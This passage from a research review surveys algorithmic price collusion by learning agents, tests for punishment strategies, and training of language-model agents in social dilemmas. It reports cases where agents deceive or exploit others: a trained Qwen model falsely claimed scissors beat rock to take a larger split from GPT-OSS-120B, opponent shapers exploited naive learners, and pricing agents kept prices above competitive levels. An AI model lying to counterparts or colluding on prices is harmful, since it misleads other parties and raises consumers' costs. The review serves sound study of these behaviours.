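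Agents can also keep prices high by running the same experiments at the same time. Klein describes a study by Hansen, Misra and Pai in which each firm always tries the price with the highest potential profit, given how uncertain its estimates are. When demand is not too noisy, the firms find the same prices promising and test them together, so neither learns what it could earn by undercutting the other.

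Both sides accept that some high prices are by-products of learning. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, say that pricing algorithms sometimes charge more than the competitive price even in markets where collusion is impossible by design. They call this collusion "spurious" and study how it depends on the rate and type of exploration. The two sides disagree about how many of the published results are spurious.

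Abada and Lambin argued in 2023 that fading exploration is a key cause of cooperative pricing and that the apparent punishments may be artefacts of learning. Meylahn and Schäfer answer with simulations in which cooperation could dominate even though exploration never faded. Cooperation could still be a by-product of learning, since Banchio and Mantegazza's memoryless agents also cooperate while exploring at a constant rate. But Meylahn and Schäfer's formula relies on the value gap that a partner's punishment creates, so its success favours the strategic account in the two-action game.

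If cooperation and defection are both stable for agents without memory, random disturbances will occasionally move the agents from one to the other. Meylahn and Schäfer cite a 2024 study by Dolgopolov that analyses the memoryless prisoner's dilemma using stochastic stability, a method for finding where the agents will still spend their time as such disturbances become very rare.

### What petrol prices can show

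It is hard to know how far this applies to real markets, partly because the simulated agents learn slowly. At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, a session took 850,000 periods on average. A firm that changed its price once an hour would need 97 years to get through that many periods. Calvano and colleagues leave the timescale as an open issue. *Artificial Collusion*, a critical analysis of Q-learning in pricing, concludes that the algorithm can learn collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective.

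The main field evidence is Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu's study of German petrol stations, published in final form in 2024. The researchers could not observe which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from changes in each station's pricing behaviour between 2016 and 2019. Klein's 2020 revision describes an earlier version of the study, in which margins rose where stations had competitors, by 28% on average if both stations in a two-station market had adopted the software. The rise was gradual, which Klein sees as consistent with agents learning to coordinate.

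The pattern counts against the explanation that the software simply helps a station predict demand, since a station without competitors should then have benefited too. But it fits both punishment and coupling, because each requires several learning agents and could take time to develop. Banchio and Mantegazza argue that the outcomes of coupling are indistinguishable from those in a market where firms punish one another but cannot monitor each other perfectly. Even a price war in the data would not show which account is right, because the memoryless agents in the worked example also had a short one.

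To choose a remedy, regulators would need to know whether collusion is a strategy or a by-product of learning. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) treats the strategies of colluding Q-learners as an implicit code of punishments and proposes to detect and dismantle it. If the agents collude without such a code, there is nothing to detect or dismantle.

### Tests that could separate the accounts

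Researchers can switch off a simulated agent's learning, force its partner to deviate, take away its memory, or search for the best possible reply to it, none of which they can do with a petrol station. The two accounts predict different results for these tests, shown here for the running payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9.

| Test | Two win-stay, lose-shift players | Two memoryless cooperators |
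|---|---|---|
| Force one defection with learning off | The partner defects, then both cooperate again | The partner keeps cooperating |
| Remove memory and train again | Cooperation should disappear | Nothing changes |
| Find the best reply to the frozen partner | Keep cooperating, for no gain | Always defect, for 50 instead of 40 |

Learning has to be off in the first test. Otherwise, a change of values like agent B's in the worked example would look like punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the market designed by Calvano and colleagues, then froze the learners' strategies. Forced price cuts had much the same effect as before. The rival cut its price in nearly every pair, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

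Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also forced one agent in each pair to raise its price. The rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, a response that Epivent and Lambin had already found in the same market. In 914 pairs, all 225 states eventually led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the agents return to their usual prices after any disturbance, and that this return is not evidence of a rule for deterring defection.

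This finding weakens the strategic account less than Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest. Calvano and colleagues reported that the agents returned to their usual prices from every state in 92% of sessions, and took this as a sign that the agents could restart cooperation. Two win-stay, lose-shift players also return to mutual cooperation from every state within two rounds, even though their strategy punishes defection. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso themselves acknowledge that a punishing rule may respond to any departure from the usual prices, including an increase.

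They also paired agents from different training runs. On a scale from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.13. A drop would be expected on either account, because an agent that punishes departures from the prices it shares with one partner would also punish a new partner that charges a different price. But the average was just as low when the two agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so what the agents had learned worked only with the partner they had learned it with. Two win-stay, lose-shift players, by contrast, would cooperate even if they came from different runs.

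Removing the agents' memory brought prices close to the competitive level in the market that Calvano and colleagues studied, as the strategic account predicts, but Banchio and Mantegazza's agents cooperated without any memory. Removing memory can therefore show that punishment isn't needed in a particular game. The result is less conclusive when cooperation disappears, because removing memory also changes how many values an agent has to learn and how often it updates each one.

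Calculating the best reply tests deterrence more directly than forcing a one-period price cut, because a different deviation might be profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable plan against each frozen agent, taking all its later reactions into account. On average, this plan earned 17.5% more than the agents' usual behaviour. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best reply, and both agents were doing so in only one pair. The partners' reactions made a single undercut unprofitable, but there were better deviations that the agents had never found.

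They attribute this to fading exploration. The agents increasingly visit only states close to their usual prices, so much of the table holds starting values or estimates based on a few samples. Calvano and colleagues' agents sampled more widely. In their main setting, random exploration alone updated each entry about 20 times on average. But many of those samples came while the rival was also choosing at random, so they may be a poor guide to how it behaves later.

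Nobody can calculate an exact best reply to a large neural network, but researchers can freeze the network and train a new agent against it. When Weis and colleagues did this with their in-context learners, the new agent learned to extort those learners.

The figures for pricing agents still conflict. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions, both agents were playing best replies, at least in the states they reached. They describe computing each agent's best reply to its rival's final strategy, with later rewards included, although Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the check covered only one-step improvements. Klein also used a full calculation and found that about two-thirds of runs with seven prices passed, compared with almost none with 25.

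Differences in training may explain part of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained for a fixed two million periods and restarted play from a random state every 10,000. When they trained five pairs under the original stopping rule and without restarts, the average gain from the best reply fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to show whether half of such sessions end in mutual best replies, but the same calculation on a thousand pairs trained in the original way would be enough.

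## Do agents represent "cooperate or defect" as a general choice?

The pricing agents that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained kept prices high with a familiar partner, but most of that cooperation disappeared when they met a stranger. Other agents adjust well to new partners, and it is tempting to say that they have learned when to cooperate. That could mean three different things:

- The agent behaves conditionally, cooperating after some events and defecting after others.
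- The agent stores information about its co-player, such as how likely it is to retaliate.
- The agent has a general variable for cooperating or defecting, which it uses with new partners and in new games.

Most of the agents described so far behave conditionally. Some also store information about their partners, although the most direct evidence of this comes from a game with no dilemma. There is very little evidence that agents represent "cooperate or defect" as a general variable.

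### Two tables with nothing in common

Suppose an agent plays two repeated prisoner's dilemmas with the same partner. In one, each player sets a high or a low price. In the other, each player goes fishing and either spares the young fish or takes them. The agent has learned win-stay, lose-shift in both games, so it has two tables of eight action values each. If the partner undercuts it, in the next pricing round the agent looks up the row for "only the co-player defected", where the low price has the higher value, and it retaliates. But if the two go fishing next, the agent uses its fishing table, and if both players spared the young fish last time, it spares them again. The agent's behaviour is conditional within each game, but a defection in one game doesn't affect what it does in the other.

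A different agent might keep a single number for how to treat this partner and use it to choose a price or a catch, depending on the game. The partner's price cut would lower that number, so the agent would retaliate in whichever game came next.

A third game would test whether an agent works this way better than retaliation that carries over from one game to the other. An agent with tables could also learn to punish a price cut by overfishing, if each table had a row for every possible last round in either game (eight rows instead of four). But its tables would have no learned values for a third game, so it would have to start again, whereas an agent with the single number would only have to learn which of the new moves is the cooperative one.

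A designer can also build in a general variable, as Morri and colleagues did when they used a sign to separate cooperative action values from defecting ones. This doesn't show whether an agent would develop such a variable by itself.

### What recurrent agents remember about a partner

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) studied what recurrent agents store about their partners. They trained the agents in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two players share a kitchen and make as many soups as they can. Both players get the same reward, so neither can gain by defecting. The partners differ in ability. Each has one waiting time between actions when preparing ingredients and another when serving soup. The agent isn't told these times, but it decides which job its partner does, so it benefits from learning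 them.

The researchers then trained linear probes on the agents' memory. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of a network's internal activity to make a prediction, in this case how fast the partner was at one of the jobs. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than ones trained on random data. They became more accurate as the agent saw more of its partner, and they were most accurate for agents that had trained with varied partners and could direct them. Accuracy was much lower for agents that had trained with the same variety but couldn't direct their partners, and lower even than for agents that had only ever trained with one partner.

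The agents' behaviour fits these results. When a partner with the opposite strengths replaced the first one halfway through an episode, the agent reassigned the jobs and soup production recovered. In another experiment, the agents could see only the square they stood on, and their partners ranged from competent to erratic. Agents trained with varied partners still averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for a network without memory.

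Still, the probes recovered some information even from agents that had trained with a single partner and so had no need to tell partners apart. A recurrent network's inputs depend partly on its partner, so its memory is likely to hold some trace of the partner whether or not the agent uses it. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that it affects what the agent does. To test that, the researchers would have had to alter the memory. As future work, they suggest copying one agent's memory into another agent or another task.

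How fast a partner serves soup also doesn't show whether it would exploit a cooperator. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained did face a dilemma, and they adapted to their specific opponent within an episode, so they must have retained some information about that opponent. But this evidence comes from how the agents played, so it doesn't show how they represented that information.

Players that explicitly model their opponents are much older. In the late 1990s, Taiji and Ikegami, in *Dynamics of Internal Models in Game Players*, gave players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma a recurrent network that learned to predict the opponent's next move. Before each move, a player used the network to predict the opponent's responses to every possible sequence of the player's next ten moves, and followed the best sequence. After ten opening rounds against tit for tat, the network had learned that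 strategy perfectly, and the player cooperated for at least the next hundred rounds. Against a more forgiving opponent, which retaliated only after two defections in a row, the player learned to alternate between defecting and cooperating.

When two of these players played each other, each began with the belief that the other played tit for tat, but cooperation soon broke down, and after 210 rounds both defected permanently. Each was trying to fit a fixed strategy to an opponent that didn't have one. A more sophisticated player, which assumed that its opponent was modelling it, also ended up in mutual defection against a copy of itself. So an agent can be very good at modelling its co-player and still have no lasting tendency to cooperate.

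*Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that uses a model of the opponent to compute its action values. One part of the network learns a description of the opponent from its past behaviour. In one version, the network computes several sets of action values and uses the description to decide how much weight each set gets. The researchers tested the network in a simple soccer game against an opponent that attacked in some games and defended in others. Against the attacking opponent, an ordinary deep Q-network averaged a reward of 0.81, the new network 0.87, and a network trained only against attackers 0.90. Against the defending opponent, the ordinary network, the new network and a network trained only against defenders did about equally well. The weights adjust the action values to the type of opponent, but the researchers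 built this mechanism into the network, and two-player soccer offers no chance to cooperate.

### Cooperation with strangers

Axelrod's tournaments tested strategies against unfamiliar opponents, since each entry had to play whatever other people had submitted. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a standard test of this kind for learning agents, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it. Agents train in a game and then play it with co-players they did not encounter in training. Most of the test scenarios have mixed motives, meaning that the players' interests partly conflict.

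The Melting Pot contest drew 23 teams and tested their agents in 51 scenarios the teams had not seen. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner used a hand-written policy tailored to the particular games. A high score therefore doesn't require any learned variable.

Tešić and colleagues also tried to work out which social abilities each entry had. The contest's organisers had labelled each scenario with the abilities it called for, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. The analysis uses seven of these labels, and an entry's expected score in a scenario is the product of seven numbers, one for each ability. If the scenario calls for an ability, the number is the entry's estimated level of that ability. Otherwise, it is the entry's base rate. An entry with a base rate of 0.9 and a reciprocity of 0.5 has an expected score of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, in a scenario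 that calls for none of the seven abilities, and 0.9⁶ × 0.5, or about 0.27, in one that calls only for reciprocity.

The higher-scoring entries had higher base rates, so they did especially well where no social ability was needed. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocating and following conventions. Because the method infers abilities from scores and not from what the agents did, an entry that did well in a reciprocity scenario for an unrelated reason would still appear to reciprocate.

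The contest score doesn't measure how often agents that cooperate in training go on cooperating with strangers. It is the average reward of the agents under test, and an agent can earn a high reward by exploiting a generous stranger. Measuring cooperation would require counting cooperative acts before and after the change of partners. Strangers that reciprocate and strangers that defect would need separate counts, because a good conditional cooperator should stop cooperating with defectors. Some researchers use the Melting Pot games without the unfamiliar co-players. *CoDreamer* (2024), for example, trains and evaluates agents on four of the games with a single shared reward.

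*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring cooperation itself. The suite has nine environments, including Coins, Cleanup and three versions of Harvest, and trains agents at least 50 times faster than Melting Pot on the same hardware. Each environment has its own measure of cooperative behaviour, such as the number of polluted tiles that the agents clean. These measures can differ a good deal from reward. In Harvest, agents with altruistic rewards sometimes left so many apples for one another that the group's total return fell.

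Guo and colleagues also mixed agents trained on a common reward with agents trained selfishly, and measured each type's returns as the proportions changed. In the open version of Harvest, a single selfish agent was enough to severely reduce the others' returns, because it took the last apple in each patch. The cooperators tended to hold back even more instead of retaliating by taking more apples, since they had learned to leave plenty in a patch and the patches were now emptier. Their behaviour apparently depended on how many apples were left, not on who had taken the rest.

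Even a perfect result in these tests would not show that an agent has a general variable for "cooperate or defect". Melting Pot changes the co-players but keeps the game the agent trained on, so an agent that cooperates with every sensible stranger in Harvest may have learned a rule that works only in Harvest. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a 2024 contest that tested language-model agents in unfamiliar situations as well as with unfamiliar co-players, so an agent first had to find out what cooperating meant in each situation.

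### Looking for the choice inside the network

No study appears to have trained a probe for cooperation and defection on a value network in a mixed-motive game, or to have changed whether such an agent cooperates by altering an internal variable. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) uses agents' internal activity to identify which of them belong to the same group. But agents in a group in that study earn reward by choosing the same action, so the groups don't correspond to cooperators and defectors.

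The nearest work is *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026). Weng and Lee placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. All the agents shared one deep Q-network, which took as input the last move of the agent and of each neighbour. Weng and Lee mapped the activity of the network's hidden layer in two dimensions and coloured each point by the action the agent took. With little exploration during training, cooperation and defection occupied partly separate regions. With more exploration, cooperation collapsed, the regions blurred, and the average gap between the two actions' values shrank towards zero. Weng and Lee conclude that the failure lies in what the network represents.

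The separate regions are weak evidence that the network represents cooperation in any general sense. Five past moves allow only 32 different inputs, so a table of 64 action values could replace the whole network. The last layer computes each action value as a weighted sum of the hidden activity, so the gap between the two values is also a weighted sum. Every deep Q-network with two actions and this kind of last layer therefore contains a quantity whose sign shows whether it favours cooperating or defecting, even if it has learned nothing that would carry over to another game. The regions blur partly because this gap shrinks. When the two values are nearly equal, these agents choose almost at random, so the same hidden activity gets both colours.

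Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3-8B, a small open language model, that controls its choice in the prisoner's dilemma. They calculated the direction by subtracting the model's average activity on one set of prompts from its average on a contrasting set. When they fixed the activity along this direction at different levels, the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0 to 0.925, and the model still wrote fluently.

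If this direction were a general variable for cooperation, pushing it the same way should increase cooperation in other games. In the stag hunt, where the players do best by hunting a stag together but can play safe by catching a hare alone, the same push made the model choose the hare. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos take this as evidence that the direction encodes more than the word "Defect". They may be right, but the result is also strong evidence against the direction being a variable for cooperation.

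Cooperation depended heavily on how the game was worded. Three larger models cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma when asked to answer without any reasoning. When "Cooperate" and "Defect" became "Circle" and "Square" in a neutral description of the game, their cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%. New sets of prompts gave directions that were similar to one another but almost unrelated to the original direction, and fixing the activity along the new directions hardly changed the choice.

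A probe classified with perfect accuracy whether the opponent had been cooperating or defecting, but the test was easy because the opponent in each prompt had always made the same move. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examines how such information changes during repeated play, and reports that a model's view of the game rarely changes once it has settled. The paper treats internal representations as guiding the decision, but not as its only cause.

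### An experiment that could find a general variable

Methods for testing this properly already exist. Mon-Williams and colleagues cite work that isolated representations of goals in maze-solving networks and of chess concepts in AlphaZero, a game-playing program. An experiment on cooperation could go as follows.

1. Train one recurrent agent in two dilemmas whose actions have nothing in common, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma and Cleanup, with co-players that range from reciprocators to constant defectors.
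2. In the prisoner's dilemma, train a probe to predict from the agent's memory whether it is about to cooperate.
3. Apply the same probe, without retraining it, in Cleanup. See whether it can distinguish the periods when the agent does its share of the cleaning from those when it leaves the work to others.
4. While the agent plays Cleanup, shift its memory along the direction that the probe found. The agent should clean more after a shift one way and less after a shift the other way, and should still be able to find its way to the apples. A random shift of the same size should have no such effect.

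If the only co-players are reciprocators and constant defectors, a probe might detect whether the partner is friendly instead of what the agent chooses. Adding unconditional cooperators separates the two. They are friendly, but a selfish agent does best by defecting against them, so a probe for the agent's choice should predict defection. The experiment also needs to separate the choice from expected reward, since an agent that is cooperating successfully also expects to earn more.

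If the agent has only learned two separate rules, the probe should work in the prisoner's dilemma and do no better than chance in Cleanup. If the probe works in both games but shifting the memory doesn't change what the agent does, the agent stores the information without using it to choose, at least in the form that the probe reads. A general variable would have to pass both tests. A stricter experiment would repeat them in a third game, after the agent has learned to move around in it but before it has met a co-player there.

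## What happens when language-model agents are trained in social dilemmas

A language model learns to predict human text before it plays any game. That text includes arguments about fairness, advice on negotiating and many descriptions of tit for tat, so the model starts with habits that the small agents lacked and that might favor cooperation. In the experiments so far, ordinary reinforcement learning has removed this advantage, and cooperation has survived only when researchers changed the learning rule or the rewards.

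These training results are separate from a larger body of work in which researchers describe a game in a prompt (the text a model receives) and record what the model does. These prompting studies measure tendencies the model already has, so they can't show what it would learn from the game's rewards.

### Training without a value function

Many methods for training language models on rewards do not use a learned value function. A common one is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model answers the same prompt several times, and the advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

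Suppose a model gives four answers in one round of the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs are 5, 4, 1 and 0 and the co-player cooperates half the time.

| Model's answer | Co-player's move | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 4 | +1.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | +2.5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | −2.5 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | −1.5 |

The first answer has a positive advantage only because the co-player happened to cooperate. On average, cooperating scores −0.5 and defecting +0.5, so training moves the model towards defection. The comparison leaves out how the co-player will respond in later rounds.

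Counting later rounds can reverse the result. If the co-player plays grim trigger for ten rounds, a model that cooperates throughout earns 40 and one that defects throughout earns 14. In a group with two games of each kind, the average is 27, so cooperating scores +13 and defecting −13. But the reversal requires a co-player that already retaliates, and two new models may not retaliate reliably. The comparison also gives an answer no credit for changing what the co-player learns in later training.

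In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Dereck Piche, Mohammed Muqeeth and colleagues adapted GRPO to games of ten rounds. The prompt in a repeated game includes the history so far, and sampling several continuations from every point would take too much computation. Instead, they ran several complete games with the same random seed, so that chance events were identical. An action's advantage in round 4 is the player's return from round 4 onwards minus the average return from round 4 onwards in the other games. But by then the games have different histories, so the average doesn't estimate what the player could expect in its own situation. After three rounds of mutual defection, a sensible move may score worse than a poor move in a game where both players had cooperated.

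The choice of an agent trained this way depends on the network's weights, which define its policy, and on the prompt, which usually lists past moves. The agent has no action-value gap to inspect. The probabilities of its two answers show which one it favours, but not how much reward it could expect from either. Some language-model agents do have a value function, such as the PPO agents in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), which learn one alongside the policy. It only guides training, and the agents still choose their moves with the policy.

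### How ordinary training ends in greed

Piche and colleagues used three games. The first was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation instead of 4. They removed the game's name and called the moves A and B to make it harder for a model to rely on its training data.

Another game, Trust-and-Split, was new. In each round, two players divide ten coins, and each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, then both claim a number of coins at the same time. If the claims total more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their claims. Both then see the hands and the claims. The third game, Split No-Comm, is similar but has three kinds of item, publicly known values and no messages.

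When both players in Trust-and-Split are greedy, each claims ten coins and gets five. Those five coins are worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, so each player averages 27.5 as the hands change. Two cooperators leave all the coins to whoever values them more, and each averages 50. If only one player is greedy, it averages 52.5 and its partner averages 25. These averages form a prisoner's dilemma with a weak temptation to defect. By the grim-trigger formula, players could sustain cooperation at any discount factor above 0.1, and the agents trained at 0.96.

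The agents still learned to defect. Piche and colleagues used multi-agent GRPO in self-play to train small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, released in 2024 and 2025. Every model ended up with the payoffs of greedy play in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models' payoffs started above that level and fell during training. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models truthfully told each other their hands and then claimed all the coins.

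Sandholm and Crites, Foerster and colleagues, and others had found the same outcome with small agents. The models' knowledge of human cooperation affected their initial behavior but didn't change how they behaved after training.

### Advantage Alignment in a language model

The researchers then added Advantage Alignment, which teaches an agent to respond in kind to good or bad treatment. The method needs both players' advantages during training, which the researchers calculated by comparing games, without a value function. The agent played an earlier version of itself in about half of its training games. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from September 2024, eight times for each game.

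In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents mostly cooperated with copies of themselves and with a constant cooperator. Against a constant defector, they lost the first round and then defected. In Trust-and-Split, the researchers compared them with greedy agents from ordinary GRPO and with cooperators that GRPO had trained on the sum of both players' rewards. These are the average rewards per round:

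| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed-reward and summed-reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed-reward and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and summed-reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Like the small agents with strong concern for others, the agents trained on summed rewards do very well together and badly against a greedy partner. The Advantage Alignment agents lose little to a greedy partner. A greedy agent earns 30.0 when paired with them, less than the 41.6 they earn with each other, so their partners have no incentive to be greedy.

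Piche and colleagues describe their agents as partly exploiting unconditional cooperators, because the agents averaged 44.9 and the cooperators 37.1. But these averages cover all eight training runs, and two of the runs in this game ended in greedy play. If those two did as well against cooperators as the ordinary greedy agents, the other six averaged about 43, and so did their partners. The apparent exploitation could therefore come from the two failed runs alone. In Split No-Comm, the agents earned 134 with an unconditional cooperator, which earned 103, and two runs failed there as well.

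The other components of the method also mattered. Training in Split No-Comm ended in greedy play when the agent had no earlier versions of itself to play against. The agents in Trust-and-Split learned almost nothing without the comparison between games that shared a seed. Every run in all three games ended in greedy play when the researchers removed the alignment term. The researchers repeated each of these tests only three times.

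The method's success may also depend on the model. The successful results all come from Qwen2.5. With the same settings, all three runs of Olmo 3 7B broke down in Trust-and-Split and produced malformed text.

### Training an opponent against a frozen model

Piche and colleagues also trained new GRPO agents against their frozen Advantage Alignment agents, a test that the in-context learners of Weis and colleagues had failed. Over eight runs, the new agents learned to cooperate.

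GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, did much worse. After about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, a small Qwen model began to exploit it. The Qwen model sometimes falsely claimed that scissors beat rock, which made its hand appear to be the winning one, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the resulting split. In a single run, GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, was also vulnerable to similar claims. Both OpenAI models were on a low reasoning setting, and more reasoning might have exposed the error. Piche and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-120B reasoned about arithmetic rather than about whether the claim was true.

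The test can also miss an exploitable opponent, because the learner may have searched badly for a way to exploit it. Piche and colleagues offer no worst-case guarantee, and they note that even defining one for such games would be hard.

### Steering what another model learns

Garcia Segura and colleagues studied opponent shaping with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024. Their method, ShapeLLM, builds on M-FOS. A shaper and a naive learner play five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive learner updates its weights after every episode, while the shaper updates only after all five, so the shaper's total reward includes the effects of its behaviour on the naive learner's learning. The shaper's prompt contains the last round's moves and a running count of each outcome, so it can track how the naive learner has been changing.

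Two naive learners ended in mutual defection, each with a payoff of 1 per round. When a shaper replaced one of them, the shaper's payoff averaged 3.96 and its co-player's 0.10 over five training runs. The shaper first kept the co-player cooperating, then gradually cooperated less itself.

This is worse than extortion for the co-player, which would have earned at least 1 a round by always defecting. The evidence is also clearer than it was for M-FOS, which had inflicted a slight loss on a small naive learner. One possible reason is that a model that almost always cooperates has few chances to learn that defecting earns more. Giving one agent a richer record of the game without the shaping objective did not produce the effect.

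Shaping could also help both players. In the stag hunt, 90% of the naive pairs settled on hunting hares, but every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stags. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players benefited only when the shaper's reward was changed to make mutual cooperation its best outcome. The naive learner kept its original payoffs and still learned to cooperate, earning 2.86 a round. When the shaper instead received the sum of both players' payoffs, the equilibrium shifted to the shaper cooperating and the naive learner defecting.

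So in the prisoner's dilemma, the reward determined whether the result was fair, not the shaper's ability to steer another model. The study paired shapers only with naive learners. Two shapers might restrain each other, as the extortioners trained by Meulemans and colleagues did.

Moral rewards are a more direct attempt to build concern for others into a language model. Garcia Segura and colleagues cite work by Tennant and colleagues that trains models towards moral objectives in games of this kind. As with small agents, we need to ask whether a model trained on such a reward still protects itself when its partner defects. The agents trained on summed rewards in Trust-and-Split show that we can't tell this from high cooperation among copies.

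### Learning a strategy or recalling one

A small network has to discover reciprocity, whereas a language model may only have to recognise that tit for tat suits the situation. Labelling the moves A and B makes the game harder to recognise, but a model could still identify it from the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are the standard textbook values. Garcia Segura and colleagues kept the familiar labels C and D.

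Piche and colleagues also tested recall directly, by telling an untrained model to play tit for tat and explaining what that meant in each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model's behaviour resembled tit for tat. In the less familiar games, Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split, the prompt didn't produce robust cooperation, even though it spelled out which claims counted as cooperating and which as defecting.

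The trained agents' reciprocity in Trust-and-Split is therefore better evidence of learning than their play in the prisoner's dilemma. In one game, an agent claimed more after its partner had been greedy and went back to cooperating once the partner did. Training may still have strengthened a general idea of reciprocity that the model had picked up from text. But agents trained with ordinary GRPO started with the same knowledge and became greedy, so the difference in behavior must come from the training.

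### Longer memory in untrained play

The prompting studies use models as their developers released them. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models, released between 2023 and 2025, play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. They told each model that there was a 99% chance of another round and asked it to maximise its long-run payoff. They varied how many past rounds the model could see, from none to 80.

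In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the models could see more past rounds. In the other ten, it stayed at 95% or above. The models differed most in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of OpenAI's 2025 open models, cooperated in 99.1% of its moves when it could see one past round. When it could see 80, it cooperated in 25.3% of its moves if it answered directly and 20.6% if it wrote out its reasoning first. Five of the other models stayed at or very near 100% either way. Mistral 7B fell to 85.3% with written reasoning and stayed at 100% without it.

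The decline depends on what the history contains, not just its length. In the trust game, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced all except the last two with invented records of mutual cooperation, and cooperation largely recovered. They treat the decline as a weakness in how models handle accumulated bad experience. The recovery is limited evidence of such a weakness, since any conditional cooperator should cooperate after a record of cooperation. The harm is that two copies of a model can't return to cooperation after creating a bad record together.

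Written reasoning often reduced cooperation. In the trust game with 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, cooperated every time when it answered directly but only 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. Gemma 3 12B, however, cooperated slightly more with reasoning in the same setting. Some of the results without reasoning look odd. In a game about contributing to a shared pool, Gemma contributed 79% of the time with three rounds visible and never with any other number. Memory length can't plausibly explain that jump, so some other difference between the tests may be involved.

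Liu and colleagues then used training to test their explanation. They had noticed that models which kept cooperating wrote more about long-term benefits, so they fine-tuned Mistral 7B on examples of such reasoning from the shared-pool game. The model learned by imitating this text and received no reward from the games. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in the shared-pool game, from 17% to 96% in the traveller's dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the trust game.

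This is some of the best evidence that a tendency to cooperate can carry over to games with different moves. But 98% of the training examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The near-perfect cooperation between copies of the model also doesn't show whether it cooperates unconditionally or only when its partner does, because the two would differ only against a defector.

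### What general post-training changes

Developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant through post-training. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and then train it on preferences or rewards. In *CoopShift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) asked how these steps affect cooperation. They compared three training stages of seven open model families, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, in seven social dilemmas. The developers had not trained these models on the dilemmas.

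Copies played for 200 rounds and could see either the last 2 rounds or the last 40. Across the six games with two actions, the longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the raw models, 8 after supervised fine-tuning and 11 after the later training. With only seven model families, the change from 8 to 11 points was small enough to be chance.

With 40 rounds visible, the post-trained models also cooperated less overall. In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, with the benefit of cooperating at its highest, the raw models cooperated about 54% of the time, compared with about 16% after supervised fine-tuning and 12% at the final stage. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that post-training destroyed an inclination to cooperate, because the raw models may have been choosing almost at random. Their rate stayed between 53% and 54% even when the benefit fell by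 more than half. They didn't choose at random in every game, though, since they cooperated more than 85% of the time in another.

*CoopShift* also tests whether the models' reciprocity depends on the prospect of another round. The researchers showed models the same past records and told them either that this was the last round or that another would follow with 99% probability. In the shared-pool game, which of the two they were told changed contributions by less than 1 point on average. In a game about limiting the use of a common resource, the prospect of another round raised restraint by 15 points.

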